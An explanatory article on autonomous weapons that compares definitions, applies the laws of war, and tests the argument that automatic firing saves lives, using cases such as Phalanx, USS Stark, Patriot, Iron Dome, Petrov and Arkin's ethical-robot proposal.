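# Weapons That Fire Without a Human Trigger, and the Argument That They Save Lives

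## What it means for a weapon to fire without a human trigger

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target. Navies have had such guns since the 1980s to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. Newer designs add software that recognises vehicles or other objects in a camera image, and some fly out to search for targets. All of them fire without a specific human trigger, meaning a person's decision to fire at a particular target at that moment.

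Supporters argue that such weapons can protect soldiers and civilians, because machines react faster than people and feel neither fear nor anger. Critics answer that nobody has tested this claim, that perhaps nobody can, and that it would not settle the matter even if it were true. Governments have discussed the question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and in November a review conference gave the group two more years to work on it, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

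### Three decisions behind a shot

People build the weapon, choose its sensors, write or train its software, and set its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that will count as a target. A commander or operator then switches it on in a given place for a given length of time. With an ordinary weapon, someone then decides to fire at a particular truck or person. An autonomous weapon removes only that last decision. Any judgement a person would have exercised in making it must be exercised during setup or activation, or it is lost.

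In *Target profiles*, Moyes (2020) describes how such a weapon works. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, which can be as simple as heat, shape or speed. An analysis step then determines what to do, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions. All this happens inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part. Anews points out that the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

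A weapon can be autonomous even if a person can turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The commander can turn the gun off, but the entry counts it as autonomous because it selects and engages targets itself while it is on. The off switch is useful only if the commander has time to use it.

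People and software can make separate targeting decisions in the same strike. On 6 July 2026, during the war in Ukraine, a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then chose the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders and forensic experts inferred this from the wreckage, which held a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software, so the account is one side's interpretation of physical evidence. If they are right, the software made the last decision, but people had already put the civilians in danger by sending an armed drone to a gas station, whichever object the software picked.

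### Two definitions

Most of the debate has borrowed its definition of an autonomous weapon from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012, is internal department policy. It sorts weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that department policy had never used that phrase.

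Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." That includes supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

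Whether a weapon is autonomous then depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the Directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who picks out four tanks on a ridge has therefore selected targets. If the operator instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of that model, the operator has not selected targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

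Heyns (2013) used nearly the same wording as the Directive in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, presented to the UN Human Rights Council a few months after the Directive first appeared. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change matters less than it might seem, since the Directive defines an operator as a person, and Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, concludes that the assessment stays with a human either way.

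The newer Geneva wording, in paragraph 25 of the experts' September 2026 report, describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

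The two texts differ most over whether intention matters. The Directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous partly because crews use tactics that make it likely that the chosen target will be the only one in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The Chair of the Geneva talks set out a different test before the report's adoption. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that a design's purpose and primary function do not matter. A missile that could lock on to something nobody chose might therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva text and semi-autonomous under the Directive. This isn't certain, because the Geneva text also refers to a "specific group of targets". The Chair read that phrase as a group the attackers have selected, rather than a class from which the system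 selects, and on that point the two definitions agree.

They also differ in scope. The Directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, but leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. The main sentence of the Geneva text mentions loss of life, unlike that of the experts' earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). That draft also used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination, and Sari thinks the replacement, "operating together", is much looser. A distant sensor or a data-processing program might now count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send information to one. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

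### Where real weapons fall

It helps to ask how precisely a person had specified each weapon's target when control passed to the machine. Several of the examples below come from Michael Horowitz, who discussed them with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive.

- A remotely fired drone leaves the trigger with a person. Software may help to fly it or point out objects, but an operator decides on each shot.
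- A radar-homing missile carries out a choice that its crew has already made. The pilot picks an enemy radar and launches; some way into the flight the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with nobody supervising.
- A loitering munition is a flying bomb that can circle before it dives, and it can fall on either side of the line. If an operator picks the vehicle and software only completes the final kilometre after jamming has cut the link, as on some Ukrainian attack drones, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the software does the picking, it is autonomous.
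- A ship's gun in automatic mode, such as the American Phalanx, is a supervised autonomous weapon. When more missiles approach than the crew can deal with, an operator switches on an algorithm that aims and fires at them.
- A drone sent to find a class of target flies to an area and checks one image after another until something matches. In Horowitz's example it looks for Russian tanks, destroys the first one it finds, and nobody can recall it.
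- An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher whom AFP interviewed for Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, calls it an autonomous weapon in that sense, though the Directive excludes mines and a separate treaty bans this type for the states that have joined.

Horowitz's main point is that much of this is old. He estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of these weapons follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. He gave the round number in conversation, without a list to support it, but it is enough to refute the idea that artificial intelligence is about to remove the human trigger for the first time. The estimate is less useful for predicting how newer weapons will perform. A gun that fires at fast objects closing on a warship has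 an easier sorting problem than a drone that must tell a tank from a tractor, so the gun's good record is weak evidence that the drone will work well.

The same history helps to explain why no definition has won general agreement. A definition fixes what any later ban or restriction would cover, and a broad one would include weapons that states already own and consider useful. Horowitz says this makes it hard to discuss limits on AI without including existing systems by accident. States can use their own terms to avoid this problem. France, for instance, renounces "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but permits "partially autonomous" ones. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, some delegations at an earlier session doubted that they needed a definition at all. They said that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons does not define a nuclear weapon, and that a narrow technical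 definition of autonomous weapons would soon be out of date.

The September text is provisional. The Chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Turkey stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Campaigners were unhappy that the text was too weak. One rights group told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, that states appeared to have watered the definition down. Everyday terms do not help much either. *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for a machine that makes some decisions while a person watches, but in the Directive the word means that a person has selected the target.

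### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. It places duties on states, warring parties and individuals, and the experts' 2025 draft says expressly that the law places none on machines. Three of these duties matter most here. Horowitz mentions in passing that the radar a missile homes in on might be on top of a school, and this example can explain all three.

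Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. The attackers may aim at the radar, which is a military object, but not at the pupils.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Destroying a radar that guides missiles against a whole air force brings more advantage than destroying a spare one, and hitting a full classroom causes far more harm than hitting an empty building at night. No sensor reading can supply that comparison, because somebody has to know what the radar is for and who is underneath it.

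Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. Here they might find out when lessons end, wait until evening, choose a smaller warhead, or call off the strike if children appear.

A seeker that homes in on radar signals detects the radar but not the school. An attack with a semi-autonomous missile can still be lawful, because the planners chose that radar and could look at the building first. If they launch a weapon to search a wide area for any radar, nobody knows at launch that a school will be involved, so the planners can meet their legal duties only in advance and in general terms. The 2025 draft lists ways to do this, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Where no such limits suffice, the weapon may already be illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026)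 holds that existing law prohibits any weapon that its users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

### The life-saving argument, premise by premise

The case for letting such weapons fire by themselves usually arrives as a list of advantages. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece that also wants firm rules, expects responsible governments to use them to reduce the risk to their troops, intercept threats and strike legitimate targets more precisely. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command was blunter about soldiers' nerves in 2005, in words that *Warfare* quotes: "They're not afraid." Put in order, the argument runs:

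1. People are too slow. In some attacks nobody can decide on each shot in time.
2. Fear and anger make people err, and kill those they should have spared.
3. Machines can identify lawful targets at least as well as people can.
4. So automatic firing causes fewer wrongful deaths.

The first premise is most plausible for the ship's gun, where the lives at stake are mainly the crew's. Saving sailors is a real benefit, but evidence for it does not show that these weapons kill fewer civilians.

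The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a fast and fearless machine that mistakes farmers for fighters only makes the mistake sooner. Such errors, in which the machine wrongly classes people or objects as lawful targets, are called false positives. Even a machine with no false positives would satisfy only the duty of distinction, because it could correctly identify the radar on the school roof and still kill a disproportionate number of children.

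There is also a gap between a lower error rate and fewer deaths. If $N$ is the number of engagements, $p$ the share of them that are wrongful and $d$ the average number of wrongful deaths in each of those, the total is

$$D = N \times p \times d.$$

As an invented example, suppose a machine halves $p$ and leaves $d$ unchanged, but armies fire three times as often because they no longer need a person for every shot. Then $D$ rises by half. The argument depends on $N$ staying roughly the same or falling, which none of the first three premises implies.

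Finally, the list leaves out a premise on which all the rest depend:

5. Someone can show that the conclusion is true.

Showing this would require comparing the machine's errors with a human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. Instead of a count, Horowitz offers a reason for trust: nobody wants weapons to work more than the militaries whose lives depend on them. That is a fair reason to expect serious testing of whether a weapon hits what its users want hit, but a weaker reason to expect a careful count of the civilians it kills. An outside count would also be hard because, according to Anews, public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack.

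## The argument from speed, and what automatic defences have saved

The premise that people are too slow is the easiest part of the life-saving argument to check, because it depends on distances and speeds. Before an incoming missile arrives, the defenders have to detect it, classify it as a threat, decide to shoot, and fire. They also have to hit it far enough away that the wreckage does not strike them. If there is no time for a person to decide during the attack, somebody must have made the decision earlier, by switching on a weapon that fires by itself.

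### How much time there is

Anti-ship missiles often fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar. If the antenna stands $h_a$ metres above the water and the missile flies at $h_m$ metres, the radar can first pick it up at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_a}+\sqrt{h_m}\right).$$

The factor 4.12 allows for the air bending the radar beam slightly downwards. With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers it in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31 seconds.

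A person does not get all of this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar and software need 10 seconds to establish a track and classify it, that aiming and firing take 5 seconds, and that the shells fly for 2. Suppose also that the ship has to hit the missile at least 1.5 kilometres out. A missile of speed $v$ then leaves a person

$$t = \frac{d - 1.5\ \text{km}}{v} - 17\ \text{s}.$$

| Threat | First detected at | Speed | Time to impact | Left for a person |
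|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile, detected at the horizon | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 s | about 70 s |
| Faster missile, detected at the horizon | 28 km | 900 m/s | 31 s | about 12 s |
| Slower missile, detected late | 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | about 11 s |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.3 s | none |

Seventy seconds is ample for a trained crew, and crews have worked within about twelve, though that is tight. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reports what the captain of that American destroyer said after nearly eight months of attacks by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. His crew took between nine and 20 seconds to detect a missile, work out whether it was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck. He declined to give details of the weapons the ship used, so it is unclear from his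 account how much of the work the ship's software did. His account does suggest that people who expect an attack and have practised for it can still play a part when the deadline is short.

The number of missiles can be a bigger problem than their speed. If four of the faster missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has three seconds per missile instead of 12. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), Jan van Tol, a retired US Navy captain, said it remained to be seen how American destroyers would cope with coordinated salvos. Judging by the US military's press statements, they had mostly been shooting down one or two weapons at a time.

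Nobody could recognise a rocket fired at a vehicle, judge it and respond before it hit, because people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The premise that humans are too slow is therefore true for these rockets, but false for a lone missile detected at the horizon. Between these cases, it depends on how late the radar detects the threats and how many arrive at once.

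### What a ship's gun does by itself

Phalanx, the American close-in gun, is the standard example of a weapon for the late and crowded cases. It is a 20-millimetre cannon with its own radars and computer, used as a last resort when longer-range missiles have failed or had no chance to fire. In automatic mode, an engagement runs as follows.

1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and picks up a contact.
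2. The computer compares the contact's range, speed and course with set limits. A fast contact closing on the ship counts as a threat. Naval News' *Close Call in the Red Sea*, an opinion piece, adds that the gun ignores contacts that have already passed the ship.
3. A tracking radar follows the contact, and the computer calculates where to aim so that shells and target will meet.
4. The gun fires, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar follows the shells as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between them.
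5. When the radar data indicate a kill, the gun stops firing and the computer turns to the next threat.

The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can perform this whole sequence autonomously. In manual mode, the computer does the same work until it recommends fire, and an operator then pulls the trigger. Switching to automatic removes the operator's trigger pull but does not change how the weapon classifies targets. An operator can still break off an engagement if there is time.

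The target profile is a pattern of movement and doesn't establish who owns the contact or who is on board, so a friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship might fit it. The crew has to deal with that risk beforehand. Under the U.S. Navy's (2025) occupational standards, sailors enter the fire-control parameters, classify and prioritise air contacts, and write planned responses. They also choose the mode, maintain the gun and turn the ship so that its superstructure does not block the line of fire. *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, says that newer versions have added control stations that let operators track and identify a target by sight before engaging it, though this helps only when they have time to look.

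### Stark and Gravely

Two attacks on American warships show that lives can depend on such a gun. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The formal investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the ship never fired a weapon; its Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout.

The crew had some time to react. They were tracking the aircraft by about 21:01. At 21:05 it turned towards the ship from some 32 nautical miles away, and nobody in the command centre noticed. The pilot launched the first missile at about 21:07 and it struck at about 21:09, a longer warning than the 92 seconds in the calculation. But the sailor who operated the gun had gone to the toilet nearly twenty minutes before the hit, and his position was still empty. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at about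 the moment of launch and at first took it for a ship. When he finally reported a missile, the message did not reach the officer in charge of the ship's defence.

Captain Glenn Brindel gave a different account three days after the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said that the crew had only a few seconds and was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. He said he did not normally leave it in automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The investigators contradicted him about the gun's mode, but his reason matters either way because he was weighing the danger of a missile against the danger of firing on a harmless aircraft.

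Automatic mode might not have saved the ship that evening. Stark never turned to clear its weapons' line of fire. The gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it in practice since March. Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* cites unnamed sources who were troubled that the gun had sounded no alarm, though they knew of no evidence that it could not have fired. If the gun was in stand-by, that alone may explain the silence. Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the Navy's finding that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". An automatic gun would have had the real advantage of not needing an operator in his seat, but it would still have needed people to repair it, point the ship the right way and switch it on.

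On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthis had fired towards the Red Sea, with no injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the region. CENTCOM did not name the weapon Gravely used, but CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* quotes officials as saying it was Phalanx, in its first use of the campaign. They said it destroyed the missile within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which would cover one nautical mile in about six seconds.

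This is good evidence that the gun works against a real missile. It is weaker evidence for automatic firing, because none of these accounts specifies the gun's mode. The Naval News piece infers that it was automatic because ships in dangerous waters run the gun that way, but calls its own analysis speculative. Automatic firing is plausible at that range, though the crew may also have followed the missile for a minute before someone pressed the button. The Navy also hasn't explained why no longer-range weapon stopped the missile first. Van Tol called relying on the gun "not an optimal situation".

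Any figure for the number of lives the gun saved is a guess. The 37 deaths on Stark give a rough idea of how many people a successful attack can kill, but that attack involved two missiles and a smaller ship. A missile that gets past every defence can also still miss.

### The Pentagon's version in 2026

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the current version of the argument from speed on a podcast in March 2026, while explaining his department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, he imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. His example involved Golden Dome, a planned missile defence that would put American weapons in space. He said human operators might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at, while an autonomous response would carry little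 risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He then asked who could oppose a laser that autonomously shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Ninety seconds does not by itself rule out a human decision, as the experience of the Carney's crew suggests. But a missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in that time, and an interceptor may need most of the 90 seconds to reach it, which could leave almost no time to decide. Whether a person could make the decision depends on how the 90 seconds divide up, which Michael does not say. His remark about eyesight concerns accuracy rather than speed, and it supports giving operators better sensors as much as it supports replacing the operators. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that the programme's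 leaders want artificial intelligence for faster decisions. Software could also serve that aim by helping a person decide.

Michael calls the risk low because the weapon would shoot at an incoming object in a nearly empty place. Opponents of autonomous weapons accept much of this. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that defences against incoming projectiles, such as Phalanx, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, notes that older weapons triggered by sensors were mostly defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operators, with narrow target profiles. Speed makes automatic firing useful in missile defence, but the two sides are fairly close on it because the kind of target makes it tolerable.

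The laser is a harder case than Michael's question implies. The air above a base also holds the base's own drones, helicopters bringing in the wounded, and perhaps civilian aircraft, and the shape and speed of a small drone do not show who owns it. Soldiers can sleep because somebody else is on watch. That person would probably have time to approve a shot at a single slow drone detected several kilometres away, but may well not have time if fifty arrive at once.

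### What the interception counts are worth

Defenders of automatic weapons can point to many interceptions. But an interception does not necessarily save a life, and later scrutiny has cast doubt on many of the official counts.

The best-documented dispute concerns Patriot, the American air-defence missile, in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and that February President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later claimed success in about 80 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, then lowered these figures in 1992 to 70 and 40 percent. In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The auditors said the Army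 had not collected the data needed to determine the true success rate, and the 9 percent figure was not an estimate of it. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that Patriot had destroyed few warheads or none. Critics answered that ordinary video records too few frames per second to capture such fast collisions.

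The failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 is undisputed. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. As a result, the software searched for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky and lost it. The battery did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Removing the human trigger would not have saved them, because the error came before any decision to fire.

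Patriot can launch automatically or wait for its crew to act. The headline success rates do not separate automatic launches from those ordered by the crew, so even the Army's highest figure could not show how many people automatic firing saved.

Israel's Iron Dome has a stronger claim. Its radar follows a rocket, its software predicts where the rocket will land, and the battery does not fire at those heading for open ground. Israeli officials usually say it stops about 90 percent of the rockets it tries to stop. Postol disputed this too. He concluded from videos of the 2012 fighting that most interceptors had approached at the wrong angle to destroy a warhead, and he put the true rate at 10 percent or less. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, instead compared casualties, damage and rocket numbers across several conflicts. He estimated that Iron Dome stopped fewer than a third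 of threatening rockets in 2012 but between 59 and 75 percent in 2014.

Armstrong also estimated the number of lives saved, which hardly anyone else has done. He put it at three to six for 2014, far below the hundreds of interceptions that Israel reported. Most rockets kill nobody even when they land, and sirens and shelters were protecting the same people. His estimate rests on assumptions about what the rockets would otherwise have done, and it doesn't cover years with heavier attacks. It does show why the number of interceptions shouldn't be taken as the number of lives saved. Iron Dome's software sorts the incoming rockets, but soldiers have described authorising launches themselves, so the 90 percent figure largely reflects people and software working together at speed.

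Vehicle defences are the clearest case of automatic firing. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, covers these "active protection systems" alongside Phalanx and Patriot. They detect a rocket or missile close to a tank and destroy it within a third of a second, which is too fast for a crew member to approve the shot. Israel has used one of them, Trophy, in combat since 2011. Its military credits Trophy with saving crews, though outsiders have no full count to check. Anyone it saved would have died if a person had needed to fire it. The burst can also injure infantry or bystanders near the vehicle, so the crew has to consider them before switching the system on.

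The newest group is guns and lasers used against drones, and most of the claims about them come from their makers and owners. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy command that develops ship systems, the United States has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery and mortar shells, and as a platform for laser weapons. In 2025 Israel announced that its lasers, operated by air-defence soldiers, had shot down dozens of drones. The same year, the Ukrainian developers of the Sky Sentinel gun turret said that a prototype had shot down several attack drones with very little human help. That is closer to automatic firing, but the claim is the developers' own and covers only a few drones.

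Barrett reported in September 2026 on a conference panel with Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus. The American firm sells directed-energy weapons, which disable drones with beams instead of projectiles. Hiatt said that threats now leave only seconds to respond, and that people would begin inside the decision loop and end up outside it. Although he wants the human trigger gone, he described the present task as building enough trust that soldiers would "push that button", so the weapons he was discussing still have one.

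### When waiting protects

Speed argues for automatic firing only where waiting forfeits the defence. A simple comparison makes this more exact. Let $q$ be the chance that a contact is a real attack, and $L$ the number of people the attack would kill. Let $F$ be the number who would die if the weapon fired at something harmless. Waiting for a person lowers the chance of stopping a real attack by $\Delta s$, and lowers the chance of shooting at something harmless by $\Delta w$. Automatic firing then saves lives on balance if

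$$q \, \Delta s \, L > (1-q)\, \Delta w \, F.$$

The numbers in this example of a ship's gun are invented. A missile would kill 40 sailors, and waiting for a human check halves the chance of stopping it. A harmless aircraft carries ten people, and the check would prevent nine in ten mistaken shots. If 99 percent of the contacts that fit the target profile are hostile, waiting adds an average of 19.8 deaths per contact among the sailors and prevents 0.09 aboard harmless aircraft, so the crew should switch to automatic. On a quiet patrol, where only 5 percent are hostile, waiting adds 1 death and prevents about 8.6, so the crew should keep the human check even though the missile is just as fast.

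This is roughly the choice that Brindel described. The rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly, and on most evenings in the Gulf a gun that fired only on a person's command was safer for everybody. The mistaken shootdowns by American air defences in 1988 and 2003 suggest that he was right to worry about hitting the wrong aircraft.

The comparison also shows that little of the argument applies to weapons that search for targets. If a drone waits ten seconds for a human to approve a strike on a parked truck, the truck may drive off, or jamming may have cut the radio link. Those are military losses, but they usually amount to a missed opportunity, which is smaller and less certain than the harm from a missile hitting a ship. The drone also has more difficulty telling targets from harmless objects, so it is more likely to hit the wrong thing. Calling both uses "defensive" because both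 protect soldiers hides these differences.

Sometimes delay protects people. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more. His job was to pass the warning up, but he doubted it because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar had picked up nothing. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

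A missile from the United States would have taken around half an hour to arrive, so the Soviet Union lost little by doubting the alarm for a few minutes. Firing back would not have stopped the missiles anyway. In the inequality, $\Delta s$ was close to zero, while $F$ was many millions. An interceptor launched at the same false alarm would probably have hit nothing and killed nobody, which is why Michael's example sounds so much safer. The Associated Press paraphrased his automatic response as a "counterattack", but he described shooting at the incoming missile. His claim of low risk is reasonable for a defence that fires only at the missile. It would not cover a system that also struck back at whoever seemed to have launched it, which would be more dangerous still if the other side had automated its reply too.

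Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have disbelieved the warning too. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of the warning being real were about even.

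## The argument from emotion, and Arkin's design for a robot that obeys the laws of war

Petrov was at a desk, away from combat. The second premise of the life-saving argument is that fear or anger leads some soldiers in combat to kill people they should have spared. Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who argues that robots could eventually treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. His laboratory also used US Army funding to design software meant to keep a robot within the laws of war.

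### Why a robot might behave better

Arkin gives six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), and he lists danger before emotion. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may be killed before he finds out, so soldiers sometimes shoot on suspicion. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can order it to wait or move closer for a better look, and can accept losing it if the man does turn out to be armed.

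Designers can also build robots without anger or fear. A robot that has lost the rest of its unit to a roadside bomb has no desire to take revenge on the next village.

Arkin also thinks robots need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect and ignore whatever doesn't fit. He cites the view that it helped cause the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This argument is weaker than the one about anger. Engineers can leave anger out, but any program that classifies objects from doubtful data has to weigh the data against some prior expectation. If that expectation is wrong, the program can make the same mistake as a frightened crew.

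A robot working among soldiers could also record what everyone does and report abuses, and Arkin suggests that its presence alone might prevent some. An unarmed robot could do this too. His two remaining reasons, better sensors and faster handling of information, concern accuracy more than emotion.

Arkin doesn't claim that robots would behave perfectly. His claim is comparative, so it depends on how soldiers behave now.

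### What American troops in Iraq reported

His main evidence on that is the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). In the late summer and autumn of 2006, an Army team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the survey was the first in the series to ask about ethics. About 10 percent of the troops reported mistreating civilians, defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, adds theft to the definition.

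The other answers in the table come from Arkin's summary and, for the row on killing, from Time.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

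Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations. These findings fit Arkin's view that war makes decent people behave worse.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, count 581 of the same 1,320 soldiers, or 44 percent, as willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian, against the 55 percent above. Their figure for property damage is also lower, at 31 percent. They don't explain the difference. Their results from a second survey, of 2,195 soldiers in 2007, are close to their 2006 figures, so the general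 picture seems solid.

The findings describe only some troops, though. Officials said they chose the units with the most exposure to combat, according to *Lapses found in battlefield ethics* (2007), a news report copied on the blog Crooks and Liars. The 10 percent figure also covers blows and damage to property. It doesn't measure the rate of wrongful killing, which we would need to compare soldiers with an armed robot.

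Kinne and Stojanov (2016), in *Grounding Drones' Ethical Use Reasoning*, point out a further mismatch. The survey describes a counterinsurgency, in which soldiers patrolled among civilians and could rarely tell who the enemy was. But Arkin says in his 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that in the near future his robots are meant for narrow situations in wars between states, not for counterinsurgency. He notes that soldiers commit atrocities in those wars too, but the rate of misconduct among patrols in Iraq is weak evidence of the rate among the tank crews in open country whom robots might replace.

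Later research supports the link with combat and makes trauma look less important. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) measured how strongly several factors correlated with misconduct, with zero meaning no link. The correlation was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities and 0.13 for fighting, but only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder. These figures don't establish causes, and soldiers who fight more also meet more civilians in bad circumstances.

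Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The Army took the opposite view, and between December 2007 and January 2008 the officers and sergeants of one brigade in Iraq led their own soldiers through a 60-to-90-minute training session built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed beforehand with 421 surveyed about three months afterwards. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

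The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the sessions also taught soldiers which answers their officers wanted, so the real improvement may be smaller. But if even half of it is real, less than two hours of training can raise the human baseline in Arkin's comparison, and a robot would have to do better than soldiers who have had that training.

The survey does support the idea of a robot that reports abuses, since about half the troops would have kept quiet about a killing. Kinne and Stojanov think soldiers might resent such a robot and trick, disable or reprogram it, though this is an imagined scenario that no trial has tested.

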